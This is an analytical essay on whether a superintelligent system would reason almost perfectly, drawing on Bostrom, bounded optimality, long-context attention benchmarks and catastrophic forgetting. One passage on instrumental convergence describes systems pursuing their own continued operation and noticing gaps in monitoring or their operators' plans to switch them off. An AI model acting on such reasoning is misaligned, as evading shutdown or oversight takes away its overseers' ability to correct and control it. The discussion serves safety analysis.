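# Would a superintelligent system reason almost perfectly about how to reach its goals?

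## The claim and the human limits it says a machine would lack

A superintelligence is a system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. This definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the subject much of its present vocabulary. Arguments about how such a system would behave usually start from a goal, which the system may have acquired by design or by accident, and an estimate of how well the system would pursue it. They often assume that the system would choose its means almost without error.

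Instrumental reasoning is working out which actions best serve a goal, whatever the goal is. A doctor looking for a cure and a burglar trying to open a lock both reason this way. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, treats intelligence as roughly this ability, "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". Part of the claim is then true by definition, since instrumental intelligence means being good at reaching goals. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) points out that an AI with enough of it has what it needs to reach its goal. The definition leaves open how much of this ability a machine could have, and what would still cause it to make mistakes.

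Those who expect a superintelligent system to reason very well about how to reach its goals usually compare it with people. People forget, attend to only a few things at once, reason irrationally and have to sleep. A computer seems to have none of these limits so, on this view, it should reason about its goals as people would without them.

This claim reverses an older idea from economics. In the 1950s Herbert Simon attacked economic theory's perfectly rational agent and introduced the term "bounded rationality". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, he wanted an account of rational behaviour that fits the information and computing capacity organisms actually have. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Simon as writing that human rationality is at best "an extremely crude and simplified approximation" to the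 ideal, which he blamed on the organism's psychological limits. A machine should therefore lack those limits, but it could still be short of information, the other constraint Simon named, however well it reasoned.

More recent writers argue from hardware. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, argues that human abilities are nowhere near a hard limit because they depend on one organ with a particular cell count, energy supply, signalling speed and memory capacity, and an artificial system need not share those constraints. He concludes that such systems could very likely learn and reason much better than humans can, but he does not claim that their reasoning would be near-perfect. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, from the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the bolder claim that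 the laws of physics permit minds that think tens of thousands of times faster than people, never need to sleep or eat, and can copy themselves. The speed estimate comes from comparing transistors, which switch billions of times a second, with the fastest neurons, which fire about a hundred times a second. Even if a machine needed a thousand switches in a row to do the work of one neural spike, it would still be 10,000 times faster.

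Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018) argue in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* that an artificial general intelligence need not have human limits of memory, speed or judgement. They therefore propose that its designers deliberately build in some of these limits.

### Bostrom's ten advantages

Bostrom gives the fullest list of what a machine would gain. In *Superintelligence*, he names ten advantages that he expects digital minds to have over biological ones, five of which concern hardware. AI Impacts reprints the passage in *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*.

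He begins with speed. Neurons peak at about 200 cycles a second (200 Hz), while a modern microprocessor runs at about 2 GHz, ten million times faster. Anything the brain does in under a second can take little more than a hundred steps in sequence. The brain compensates by doing many things in parallel, but many useful algorithms can't be divided up that way. Signals in the brain also travel slowly, at 120 metres a second or less, compared with 300 million for light. This limits how large a brain can be and still work as a single unit. If a message must get from any part to any other and back within ten milliseconds, a biological brain has to fit inside about a tenth of a cubic metre, while an electronic one could be as large as a dwarf planet.

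The third advantage is the number of parts. The skull and the body's energy supply limit the human brain to somewhat fewer than 100 billion neurons, whereas a supercomputer can fill a warehouse. The fourth is storage. Human working memory holds four or five chunks of information at a time. Bostrom warns against comparing that figure directly with a computer's RAM, but he expects digital minds to have larger working memories, and perhaps to see immediately relationships that people can only work out slowly. He also reports an estimate that an adult's long-term memory holds about a billion bits, a couple of orders of magnitude less than a cheap smartphone. The fifth advantage is that transistors are more reliable than neurons, a machine can have millions of extra sensors, and microprocessors don't tire after a few hours of work or decay after a few decades as brains do.

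The memory figures are less certain than they look. Trazzi and Yampolskiy count about one bit per synapse and estimate between 10^12 and 10^15 bits, at least a thousand times the estimate in Bostrom. They are counting what the brain could in theory encode, which may be far more than anyone learns in a lifetime. For working memory, they give George Miller's older figure of seven items, plus or minus two. The brain still falls short of the machine in this comparison, but these differences are a reason not to rely on the exact ratios.

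The other five advantages belong to software. Engineers can edit a program and see what changes much more easily than they can with living tissue. They can also copy it, with everything it has learned, as often as the hardware allows, whereas a human child starts out knowing nothing its parents learned. Copies that share a goal would avoid the quarrels of human groups. They could also pool memories. Bostrom imagines a billion copies that synchronise every so often, so that each one knows whatever any of them learned in the past hour. He adds that this needs standard formats, and that not every pair of machines could swap knowledge so easily. Last, a digital mind could have new modules. Sight feels effortless to people because the brain has modules dedicated to it, and a machine might have equivalent ones for engineering or business strategy.

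The list implies less about error than one might expect. Most of it concerns speed, size and number, and a reasoner with a bad method only reaches the wrong answer sooner if it runs faster. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* observes that no one thinks a pocket calculator more intelligent than a person for being quicker and more accurate at sums. Reliable transistors can prevent some errors, but they will still execute a mistaken program exactly as written. Of the four human limits, the list addresses memory and fatigue, touches on attention only briefly, and omits irrationality.

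Trazzi and Yampolskiy describe three bottlenecks in the brain that limit what a person can consciously perceive, hold in mind and act on at one time. They also cite Hick's law, under which the time a person takes to choose grows with the entropy of the options, so each doubling of the number of equally likely options adds about the same delay. A computer does not inherently have these bottlenecks, but we would have to measure whether it has others.

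### Fatigue, boredom and bias

The best source for the missing items is Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012). He considers two kinds of digital mind: uploads, which are software copies of human minds, and artificial general intelligences, which programmers build from scratch.

People procrastinate, get bored, tire and burn out, and a mind that did none of this would have a clear advantage. An upload would inherit these failings, but Sotala reports two remedies that the researcher Carl Shulman suggested. One is to save a copy of the upload while it is rested and motivated, run it until it tires, then delete it and start again from the saved copy. The other is to edit the effects of fatigue out of the emulated brain. An AI built from scratch might never get bored.

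Human reasoning is also biased. Faced with a hard question, people tend to answer an easier one without noticing. Asked how much a company will have grown in five years, they consider how fast it has grown lately and overlook whatever might end the growth. Sotala thinks a digital mind might edit the rule of thumb that produces such answers, or at least check the answers before accepting them. As evidence that some biases come from a shortage of computing power, he cites work by the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West, who found that more intelligent people are less prone to overconfidence and hindsight bias. Other errors may have a social origin. If evolution favoured beliefs that win allies rather than true ones, a mind without that history could be far better at arriving at correct theories.

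This evidence is only suggestive, since we can infer little about a machine from a correlation among humans for a few biases. The explanation that biases come from scarce computing power only partly supports the claim. Rules of thumb save effort, so a brain with more computing power could drop some of them. But any finite reasoner will meet problems too large to work through in full, and for those it will also need short cuts, which will produce errors of their own.

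Sotala acknowledges that the hardware advantages depend on hardware continuing to improve, that copying requires enough machines to run the copies, and that "nearly all of the others rely on minds being sufficiently modifiable". Minds might not be. The behaviour of a whole mind may be impossible to predict from its parts, in which case a system would have to improve itself by trial and error. Intelligence may also turn out to be a collection of special tricks, with no compact theory that a designer, or the system itself, could use to improve it. A mind that can edit its own motives may also alter itself so that it seems to be achieving its goals when it is not, a failure known as wireheading. Whether a system has a bias in the first place therefore depends on how people build it, but removing one later requires someone, possibly the system itself, to understand the system well enough to fix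 it.

Sceptics such as the technology writer Kevin Kelly and the neuroscientist Erik Hoel argue that every mind faces trade-offs, so a gain in one skill means a loss in another. A blog essay, *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, replies that the trade-offs we know about are biological. Human heads have to pass through a birth canal, neurons use a lot of energy, and our social instincts helped us reproduce in small groups, often by making us worse at general reasoning. A machine would have its own trade-offs, but nobody knows where they lie, and they could lie far beyond human ability. The essay agrees with Kelly that no intelligence can be absolute, but argues that an AI could be dangerous well short of that. This position is sensible, but it is weaker than the claim that a superintelligent system would reason almost perfectly.

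### Three readings of "near-perfect"

How large the retreat is depends on what "near-perfect" means, and for that a measure of good choices is necessary. The standard one is expected utility: the value of an action's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability, added up. For an action *a* with possible outcomes *o*,

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

where P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of the outcome if the agent takes the action and U(*o*) is the outcome's value to the agent.

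Suppose a system's goal is to get medicine to a hospital by evening, and each dose delivered counts as one unit of utility. If it takes the mountain road, it has a 70 per cent chance of delivering all 100 doses and a 30 per cent chance of delivering none, because snow may close the pass. If it takes the coast road, it is certain to arrive in time, but the trip is slow and 20 of the doses will spoil on the way.

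EU(mountain) = 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 = 70

EU(coast) = 1.0 × 80 = 80

The system should take the coast road. If a better forecast then puts the chance of an open pass at 90 per cent, the mountain road scores 90 and becomes the right choice. It remains the right choice even the one time in ten that it delivers nothing. Expected utility depends on the odds at the time of the decision, so a system could reason flawlessly and still fail to reach its goal.

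The most demanding reading of "near-perfect" is **unbounded optimality**, which means choosing the action with the highest expected utility, with no limit on computation. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, call this perfect rationality. Such an agent works from its own beliefs, so it need not know everything, but it must choose instantly. Because computation takes time, they conclude that perfectly rational agents "do not exist for non-trivial environments". Theorists have described a theoretical ideal reasoner, AIXI, by assuming it has unlimited computation. Requiring only that a program eventually get the right answer doesn't help much, because a chess program that meets this standard may take 10^50 times too long to find the correct move.

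Their alternative is **bounded optimality**: running the program that does best among all programs the given hardware can run in the time available. Write *M* for the machine, L(*M*) for the set of programs it can run, *E* for the environment, and V(*l*, *M*, *E*) for the expected utility of what happens when *M* runs program *l* in *E*. The bounded-optimal program is the one in L(*M*) for which V is highest:

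*l*\* = argmax V(*l*, *M*, *E*), over all *l* in L(*M*)

The standard now applies to programs rather than individual actions. A bounded-optimal system may blunder if a program that avoided the blunder would do worse elsewhere. It may also be weak. The best chess program that a pocket calculator can run is bounded-optimal for that calculator, but a club player would beat it.

Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, defines **instrumental efficiency** relative to a person and a domain. An agent is instrumentally efficient if its strategy always achieves at least as much utility or expected utility, by the agent's own preferences, as the best strategy that person can think of. If it is efficient relative to all of humanity, no human can think of a strategy that serves its goals better than the one it chose. Epistemic efficiency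 is the counterpart for beliefs. A superintelligence need not know how many hydrogen atoms a star contains, but no human should be able to predict that its estimate will be 10 per cent too high, because the system could follow the same reasoning and correct the estimate.

A system can be instrumentally efficient relative to all of humanity and still fall short of unbounded optimality. A chess program might pick a move with a 90 per cent chance of winning when the best move any human can suggest has an 85 per cent chance. Another move might force a win, but through a line sixty moves deep that neither the program nor any human has time to calculate. In that position the program is instrumentally efficient relative to humanity, but it falls ten percentage points short of unbounded optimality, because a reasoner with unlimited computation would have played the forced win. Whether the program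 is bounded-optimal depends on whether some other program, on the same machine and with the same time limit, would win more games.

Arbital uses real chess programs as an illustration. An ordinary player who sees one make an odd move should conclude that the move is stronger than it looks, or that the expected move was weaker. Arbital held that even programs far stronger than any champion did not meet this standard relative to all of humanity, because it was still reasonable to think that a human had occasionally found a better move. Chess programs have improved a good deal since then, but the example shows that a program can beat every human player and still fall short of the standard.

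### Where the claim does its work

The assumption matters most in predictions. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals will pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation and keeping their goals unchanged, because these help with almost anything. The thesis predicts behaviour only if the agent notices that they help, and Bostrom says that a more intelligent agent is more likely to notice. Arbital applies the same assumption to the paperclip maximiser, the field's stock example of a system that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. If a human can think of a plan Y that would yield more paperclips than plan X, one should expect the system not to adopt X. If it does adopt X, either Y had a hidden flaw or X was better than it looked. The same reasoning gives reason to doubt any safety measure that relies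 on a system overlooking what a person in its place would see, such as a gap in the monitoring or a plain sign that its operators intend to switch it off.

A commenter on Arbital's entry objected that efficiency of this kind is a sufficient condition for many interesting phenomena but "not a necessary condition for almost anything". People who worry about AI usually have in mind systems that are smarter than humans in some ways. The only thing that changes when a system becomes smarter in every way is how hard it is for humans to do anything useful. The safety problem and the economic value of AI remain the same in kind.

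The reply was that efficiency is very plausible to expect from enough cognitive power, with precedents in market prices and superhuman game-playing. Efficiency is also a compact answer to anyone who predicts that a powerful AI will do something plainly stupid. But the reply included the concession that efficiency "is often overpowered as an assumption for the conclusion being offered", which gives the objector most of what they asked for. Predicting that a system will notice an off switch requires only that it notice what a person would notice in five minutes. Efficiency in every field is needed to predict that no human plan could succeed against the system in any field, and a single reliable blind spot would undermine that argument.

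Another commenter tried to prove that a superintelligence must be efficient at everything. It would correct any bias it knew of, and by definition it would be better than humans at predicting its own remaining errors, so no human could predict one. The second premise assumes most of what the proof is meant to show. A system that outperforms people in virtually all domains may still not do so in a few, and Bostrom himself allows that an agent could be superintelligent without full instrumental rationality in every domain. Some theorists argue for the same conclusion differently, saying that a capable system will remove its own irrationality because irrationality puts it at a disadvantage.

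Even a system with no human failings would face obstacles that come from the problem itself. One reader of *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* raised two. Sorting a list of N items by comparing them takes on the order of N × log N steps, however clever the sorter, and anyone can learn only so much from a fixed set of noisy data. Of the nine cases that follow, three examine whether machines really escape the four human limits. Long documents test memory and attention, continual learning tests memory and sleep, and money pumps (series of trades that drain an inconsistent agent's money) test irrationality. The other six each isolate one thing that could still stand between a reasoner and its goal once those limits are gone: the amount of computation required, blind spots, inconsistency between attempts, errors that accumulate over a long task, missing information,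 and the wait for experiments to finish. In each case, someone has worked out the theory or measured a real system, so defenders of near-perfect reasoning have something definite to answer.

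## Long documents and the limits of memory and attention

The term "perfect memory" covers three different abilities: storing information, finding it when it is relevant, and using it. Computers store text exactly and cheaply, which makes fallible memory look like the easiest of the four human limits for a machine to escape, but storage is only the first ability. Suppose a line on page 212 of a patient's 600-page file records an allergy to penicillin. A system that helps the doctor prescribe has to store that line and find it when the doctor considers amoxicillin, even if nobody mentions allergies. It then has to work out that amoxicillin is a form of penicillin and choose a different drug.

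Language models need all three abilities. These neural networks are trained to continue text and are the basis of today's general AI systems. They process text as tokens (words or parts of words), and a model's context window is the text it can take into account at one time. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) lists several models whose windows hold about a million tokens, enough for all of *War and Peace* and far more than the handful of items human working memory can hold. The text stays in the window word for word, so if a model overlooks something there, it has failed to find it or use it.

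### How attention finds an item

Almost all language models are transformers, which are built around an operation called attention. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) explain how it works in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*. The model computes a list of numbers called a query for the token it is processing, which roughly describes what information would be relevant. It also computes a key and a value for each token in the window. The key describes what the token offers, and the value is the information the token can pass on.

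The model first compares the query with every key. Each comparison gives a score, and a better match gives a higher one. A function called the softmax then turns the scores into weights. If *s*ᵢ is the score of item *i*, its weight is

*w*ᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ) / Σ exp(*s*ⱼ)

where the sum runs over all the items in the window. The exponential makes every weight positive and exaggerates the differences between scores, and dividing by the total makes the weights sum to one. Finally, the model multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the results. The output is a weighted average of everything in the window. A transformer does this many times over, in parallel units called heads and in successive layers.

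Because the weights sum to one, every extra item takes a little weight from the others. Suppose one relevant item has a score of 10 and all the distractors have a score of 0. Since exp(10) is about 22,026 and exp(0) is 1, the weight of the relevant item is

among 1,000 items: 22,026 / (22,026 + 999) ≈ 0.96

among 1,000,000 items: 22,026 / (22,026 + 999,999) ≈ 0.02

In the longer text, 98 per cent of the output comes from irrelevant material, even though the relevant item matches the query as well as before.

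The model can make up for this with a higher score. Adding 6.9 to the score multiplies its exponential by about 1,000, which cancels the thousandfold increase in distractors and brings the weight back to 0.96. A billion items would require adding another 6.9. Longer texts therefore require sharper matching, but the required score grows only with the logarithm of the length, so this requirement doesn't set a fixed limit on length.

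A particular trained model may still be unable to produce a large enough gap between scores. Veličković and colleagues proved that if a model's scores stay within fixed bounds, as they must in a standard transformer with a finite vocabulary, the weight on any single item shrinks towards zero as the text grows. They also measured the gap between the highest and lowest scores in two small Google models processing about 4,000 tokens of code. In Gemma 2B the gap averaged 5.7 across heads. By the formula above, a head with that gap can give one token at most about 7 per cent of the weight at that length. The widest gap in the same model was 14.8, which would allow one token up to 72 per cent of the weight even among a million. So some heads could stay selective over very long texts, but most could not.

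Engineers can sharpen attention by multiplying all the scores by a factor that grows with the length of the text. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, analysed a simplified transformer and found that the factor should grow with the logarithm of the number of tokens, *n*. A much smaller factor blends the tokens into nearly the same average, while a much larger one makes each token attend only to itself, so no information passes between them. The Qwen family of models already uses log *n* scaling. In the example above, the logarithm of a million is twice the logarithm of a thousand, so the relevant item's score would rise from 10 to 20 and its weight would be above 0.99. *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* (2026) reports that a model without this kind of scaling performed poorly on texts longer than those in its training. A constant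 factor helped, and a factor that grew with position in the text helped more. Engineers can also replace the softmax. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) describes a function that gives low-scoring items a weight of exactly zero, so the score gap that keeps attention focused no longer depends on the length of the text.

These remedies work best when the distractors are plainly irrelevant. *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (Hayase and Karakida, 2026) shows that the right amount of scaling depends on how many other items score close to the top one. If eight of the distractors in the 1,000-item example score 9, the weight of the relevant item falls from 0.96 to 0.25, because each of these near-misses takes as much weight as 8,000 unrelated items. If a near-miss scores higher than the right item, sharpening the weights only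 makes the model favour the wrong one more strongly.

### From finding to using

Early tests of long-context use measured whether a model could find information. In the standard test, called the needle in a haystack, a researcher hides a sentence in a long document and asks the model about it. *Lost in the Middle* (2023), by Nelson Liu and colleagues, reported the best-known early finding, that models relied most on information near the beginning or end of the input and often missed information in the middle.

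Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) reports tests of 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4. Longer documents usually come with harder questions, so the researchers kept the question and the needle (the sentence containing the answer) fixed and varied only the amount of surrounding text. Performance fell as the text grew, and it fell faster when the needle was less similar in meaning to the question or when the text contained distractors, which resemble the needle but don't answer the question. Even one distractor lowered the scores. In one example, the question asked for the best writing advice the narrator had received from a college classmate, and a distractor gave advice from a college professor.

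In another of Chroma's experiments, models answered 306 questions about a user's past conversations. One version of the input had about 113,000 tokens, and the other contained only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did better with the short version, even though the long one contained the same facts. Claude Sonnet 4, asked how many days had passed between a gardening workshop and the planting of some tomatoes, replied that the history did not give the dates, but the dates were there. Chroma works on retrieval software and so has a commercial interest in results like these, but it published its code for others to check. Thinly spread attention is a plausible cause of the worse results with long inputs, but the experiments cannot distinguish it from other explanations.

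Position may matter less than it once did. Chroma tried eleven positions for the needle and found no notable difference. But *General Decision Models* (2026) reports that two much newer models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3, still did worst when the sentence they needed was near the middle of texts only 4,000 to 16,000 tokens long.

The best models have improved very quickly at finding things in long texts, and by September 2026 the best of them could do so reliably across a million tokens. A harder test, MRCR, gives the model a long conversation in which a user makes many similar requests, such as for poems on various topics, and asks it to reproduce the reply to one of them. On the version with eight needles, according to the March survey *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76 per cent at a million tokens, and GPT-5.4 scored 36.6 per cent between 512,000 and a million.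 By September, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the new model scored 96.3 per cent over that range and 100 per cent between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens.

Using the information in a long document has proved harder than recalling it. *LEAPS* (2026) compares several abilities as the input grows from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. Recall stays fairly stable, but state tracking (keeping up with something that changes over the course of the text) declines steadily.

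Jain and Velingker (2026), in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench*, found a much sharper drop. They gave models a list of about 26,000 random strings of letters, roughly 128,000 tokens, and asked for the one place where five strings in a row were in alphabetical order. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 97 per cent of the time. The researchers then added eight decoys, each a run of five strings with a single pair out of order. With the decoys scattered through the list, Opus's score fell to 1 per cent. With the same decoys grouped near the target, it was 98 per cent. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 followed the same pattern at lower levels:

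| Condition | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys | 97% | 62% | 43% |
| Eight scattered decoys | 1% | 0% | 2% |
| Eight decoys near the target | 98% | 70% | 64% |

The decoys resemble the near-misses in the attention example, but attention may not be the main reason for the collapse. Jain and Velingker report that models failed mostly because the test limited their output to 16,000 tokens, which left too little room to reason. With 128,000 tokens of output, GPT-5.4 reached 92 per cent on the version without decoys. When the list was the same length in tokens but held 60,000 shorter strings, the model's score dropped to 10 per cent. The amount the model had to check seems to have mattered more than the amount of text it had to hold. A short computer program could check the whole list almost instantly, and a model that can write and run programs doesn't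 need to do it by attention. The result is better evidence of how a model reasons unaided than of what a system with ordinary tools can achieve.

Wisedocs' *MLCR v1.1* describes a test that is closer to the allergy example and that no short program can solve. The test uses ten invented medical cases of 25,000 to 64,000 tokens, each with 50 to 150 visit summaries. The hardest questions require conclusions that no single page contains, such as why a patient could not return to work, or what narrowed the options for surgery over four consultations. Answers get separate marks for accuracy (nothing in them is wrong) and completeness (nothing important is missing). To pass, an answer must be both, without being excessively long.

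Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA* gives current models' results on 60 of the hardest questions. The best scores are 98.9 per cent for accuracy (GPT-6.2 Sol), 64.8 per cent for completeness (Claude Sonnet 5.5) and 43.9 per cent for passing (Claude Fable 5.2). Models now rarely state something false about the record, but they often leave out evidence that the conclusion depends on. The length of the record is not the main difficulty, since the cases would fit many times over into a million-token window. Wisedocs also padded the cases with irrelevant forms for the first release, described in its *Benchmarking LLMs For Medical Document Work*, and this had only a small effect.

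The exact figures should be read with some caution because other language models grade the answers, and they disagree. In a calibration sample, two of these models initially gave the same accuracy verdict only 12.9 per cent of the time, and better instructions raised this to 62.3 per cent. Completeness is judged against a human reference answer, so some answers marked incomplete may just reflect a different judgement of what matters. Still, a doctor could make a serious mistake after reading an answer that is entirely true but omits a patient's allergy.

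### Notes, search and summaries

People make up for poor memories with notebooks and filing cabinets. A language model can do the same if it works as an agent, using tools over many steps. Belcak and colleagues tested whether this removes the need for a long context window. They put long texts into files and gave the model ordinary search commands, so it could read a small passage at a time. On RULER, a set of artificial tasks such as finding planted facts and tracking variables, GPT-5.6 Sol recalled 65.5 per cent of the required answers when it had the whole text in its window, at lengths of 256,000 and 500,000 tokens. With search it recalled 96.4 per cent, and its context never exceeded 16,000 tokens.

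The same model did better when it read less, but the advantage was smaller on more realistic material. Its score on LongBench v2, which has questions about real documents, dialogues and code, rose from 70.8 to 72.6 per cent. On a test with about 100,000 tokens of documents per question, its score rose from 82 to 83 per cent. The leading models scored only about 70 per cent when Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced that test the year before, so most of the progress on it came from better models rather than search.

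Long tasks pose a related problem, because an agent's record of its own actions eventually fills the context window. The usual remedy is compaction, in which the model writes notes for itself and a new session starts with only the original task and those notes. Belcak and colleagues tested an extreme version in which the model updated its notes after every action and discarded everything else. On 500 real software problems, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 84.4 per cent with its full history and 82.4 per cent with only the notes.

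Other results are less favourable. On questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia articles, less drastic compaction lowered the same model's score by 1.5 to 3.3 percentage points. A weaker model, Qwen 3 Coder Next, fell from 53 to 3.6 per cent on the software problems under the tightest limit. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that compressing the context made agents decline faster as their tasks grew longer. The quality of the notes may explain part of the disagreement. Belcak and colleagues found that faithful summaries made poor notes, because they gave equal weight to everything or overemphasised whatever came up often. Good notes repeated the task almost word for word, recorded what the agent was doing and intended to do next, and kept only the facts needed for the remaining work.

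A note-taker therefore has to predict what will matter. This is a form of instrumental reasoning, and it can go wrong. Suppose a system summarises an old visit in a patient's file as "chest infection, treated with antibiotics, recovered". The summary is true but leaves out a rash that appeared on the second day. The rash didn't seem important at the time, but it matters years later when another doctor considers penicillin, because it may have been an allergic reaction.

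Some losses are unavoidable if the notes have a fixed size. Belcak and colleagues give the example of an agent that tosses coins and may later have to report any one of the results. A random sequence has no pattern that would let the agent shorten it, so notes of limited length must eventually lose some of the tosses, however intelligent the agent is. But the researchers also point out that the agent can save the full record in a file and search it when necessary. OpenAI has done something similar for GPT-6 Astra in its coding tool, Codex. The model keeps notes, and its earlier context windows remain searchable, so it can recover a test result or a requirement that the notes left out.

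Search can also fail when the searcher doesn't know what to look for. One test that Chroma describes asks which character has been to Helsinki, when the text mentions only that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum. A search for "Helsinki" finds nothing, so the model has to know that the museum is in Helsinki and think to search for it. Belcak and colleagues attribute their perfect score on the simple needle test partly to words shared by the questions and needles. In the medical file, a system that never suspects an allergy may never search for one. It could avoid this problem by rereading the whole file before every prescription, but that takes more time as the file grows.

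### Whether forgetting helps

Some psychologists doubt that a perfect memory would be an advantage. In 1991 John Anderson and Lael Schooler looked at how often words recurred in newspaper headlines and in speech to children, and how often the same people sent another email. The longer it had been since a word or sender last appeared, the less likely it was to appear soon, and human forgetting follows a similar curve. On this view, forgetting is a sensible way to rank memories, because people mostly forget what they are unlikely to need, which makes the rest easier to find.

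Gerd Gigerenzer and Henry Brighton argued in 2009 that ignoring information can improve judgement as well as save effort. For example, one simple rule for guessing which of two cities is larger is to use only the most reliable clue that distinguishes them, such as the fact that only one has a team in the top football league. Rules like this sometimes predict new cases better than methods that weigh every clue, because a method with many adjustable parts can fit the accidents of a small sample along with the real pattern, and those accidents do not recur. A simple rule describes the world more crudely but is less affected by noise.

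Defenders of near-perfect reasoning can accept all this and reply that a machine can keep everything and choose later what to ignore. This is a convincing answer to the argument for forgetting. Deleting a record can't be undone, and it only saves storage, which is cheap. If an old record is unlikely to matter, a system can rank it low in its searches and still have it when it does matter. A machine can also use simple rules. It can test a simple rule and a complicated one on data that wasn't used to develop either, then use whichever predicts better, although a small sample can mislead it in that choice too.

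Despite this reply, a system would still have to select what to read. A reasoner with unlimited computation could take in every record and give the irrelevant ones no weight, so extra information would never make its expected results worse. Extra information does make the results of real language models worse. In Chroma's comparison, models did worse with 113,000 tokens than with 300, and GPT-5.6 Sol improved on RULER when it read less. Later models may tolerate far more irrelevant text, but they will still have to decide which records to consult before they know what those records contain. A person who has forgotten the rash may have nothing left to search, whereas a system with a complete archive can correct a bad choice by searching again with different words, provided it notices that something is missing.

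## Continual learning and whether a machine needs something like sleep

Searching an archive and keeping notes don't change the model itself. A language model's lasting knowledge is in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and developers normally stop changing these before release. Whatever the model reads afterwards stays in the context window, a kind of short-term memory, and disappears when the session ends. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) compares this to anterograde amnesia, a condition in which people keep their old memories but can't form new ones. A superintelligence that worked for years would have to keep learning, and people do part of their learning while asleep.

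Human sleep relieves fatigue, gives the brain time for physical upkeep, and consolidates memories, turning fragile recent ones into lasting knowledge. Processors don't tire, as Bostrom noted. Upkeep is not much of a problem for a machine either. On one theory, connections between neurons grow stronger during the day, and deep sleep weakens them again to save energy and leave room for more learning. Artificial networks have a counterpart that requires no rest, called weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. When a computer needs repairs, its operators can move the program to another machine.

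Consolidation is a stronger reason to think a machine might need something like sleep. Lee, McLeish and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Language Models Need Sleep?* that sleeping animals can't respond to what happens around them, which suggests that sleep has a cognitive benefit large enough to outweigh this disadvantage. If that benefit comes from solving a problem that every learner faces, a machine will have to solve it too.

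### How new learning overwrites old

Neural networks tend to lose old skills when they learn new material, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. To see why, suppose a mail filter has a weight for each word and scores an email by adding up the weights of its words. Emails worth keeping should score 1, and junk should score −1. Task A is to keep an email containing "invoice" and "attached". Task B is to reject one containing "attached" and "prize". All the weights start at zero.

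The filter learns by gradient descent, which changes the weights in the direction that reduces the current error fastest. Here, it divides each correction equally between the words in the email. After task A, "invoice" and "attached" both have a weight of 0.5, so the invoice email scores 1. The prize email scores 0.5 because it also contains "attached". Training on task B lowers the prize email's score to −1 by subtracting 0.75 from the weight of each of its two words. The weight of "attached" is now −0.25, so the invoice email scores only 0.25.

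The error on task B does not depend on the invoice email, so nothing in gradient descent preserves the weights that task A needs. The damage is worse when the emails share more words. If each email had three words and the two emails shared two of them, the same procedure would reduce the invoice email's score to −0.11, and the filter would start throwing invoices away.

The filter has room for both tasks, and it can learn both if training alternates between them:

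| Latest training | "invoice" | "attached" | "prize" | Invoice email's score | Prize email's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Task B | 0.50 | −0.25 | −0.75 | 0.25 | −1 |
| Task A again | 0.88 | 0.13 | −0.75 | 1 | −0.63 |
| Task B again | 0.88 | −0.06 | −0.94 | 0.81 | −1 |
| After many rounds | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

Interleaved training, which mixes old material with new, also works in large networks, but the learner has to revisit the old material whenever it learns something new. Behrouz and colleagues note that developers can retrain a language model on its old and new data together, but that this costs too much to do often.

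### A fast store and a slow one

In 1995, James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed that the brain handles this problem with two complementary learning systems. The hippocampus records particular experiences quickly, sometimes after one exposure. The neocortex changes slowly and learns what many experiences have in common. During sleep and quiet rest, the hippocampus replays recent experiences to the neocortex, which can absorb them gradually, mixed with older material. A single system would have trouble doing both jobs, because changing its weights enough to record one event would also damage what it had already learned. According to *Sleep prevents catastrophic forgetting in spiking neural networks*, researchers originally regarded interleaved training as an approximation of what the sleeping brain does.

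A machine could replay its past exactly by storing all its training data. *A neural network account of memory replay and knowledge consolidation* argues that storing every experience is impractical for a brain, which might do better to replay typical examples that it makes up. Van de Ven, Siegelmann and Tolias (2020) report in *Brain-inspired replay for continual learning with artificial neural networks* that such "generative replay" can prevent catastrophic forgetting in artificial networks on toy problems, and does so surprisingly efficiently.

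Tadros, Krishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Sleep-like unsupervised replay reduces catastrophic forgetting in artificial neural networks*, tried something closer to sleep. They taught a small network to recognise handwritten digits two at a time, starting with 0 and 1, and added a sleep phase after each pair. During sleep, the network received random dots instead of digits. The only information the researchers kept from earlier training was the average brightness of each pixel. A local rule strengthened the connection between two neurons when they fired one after the other, and weakened it when the receiving neuron fired while the sending one was silent.

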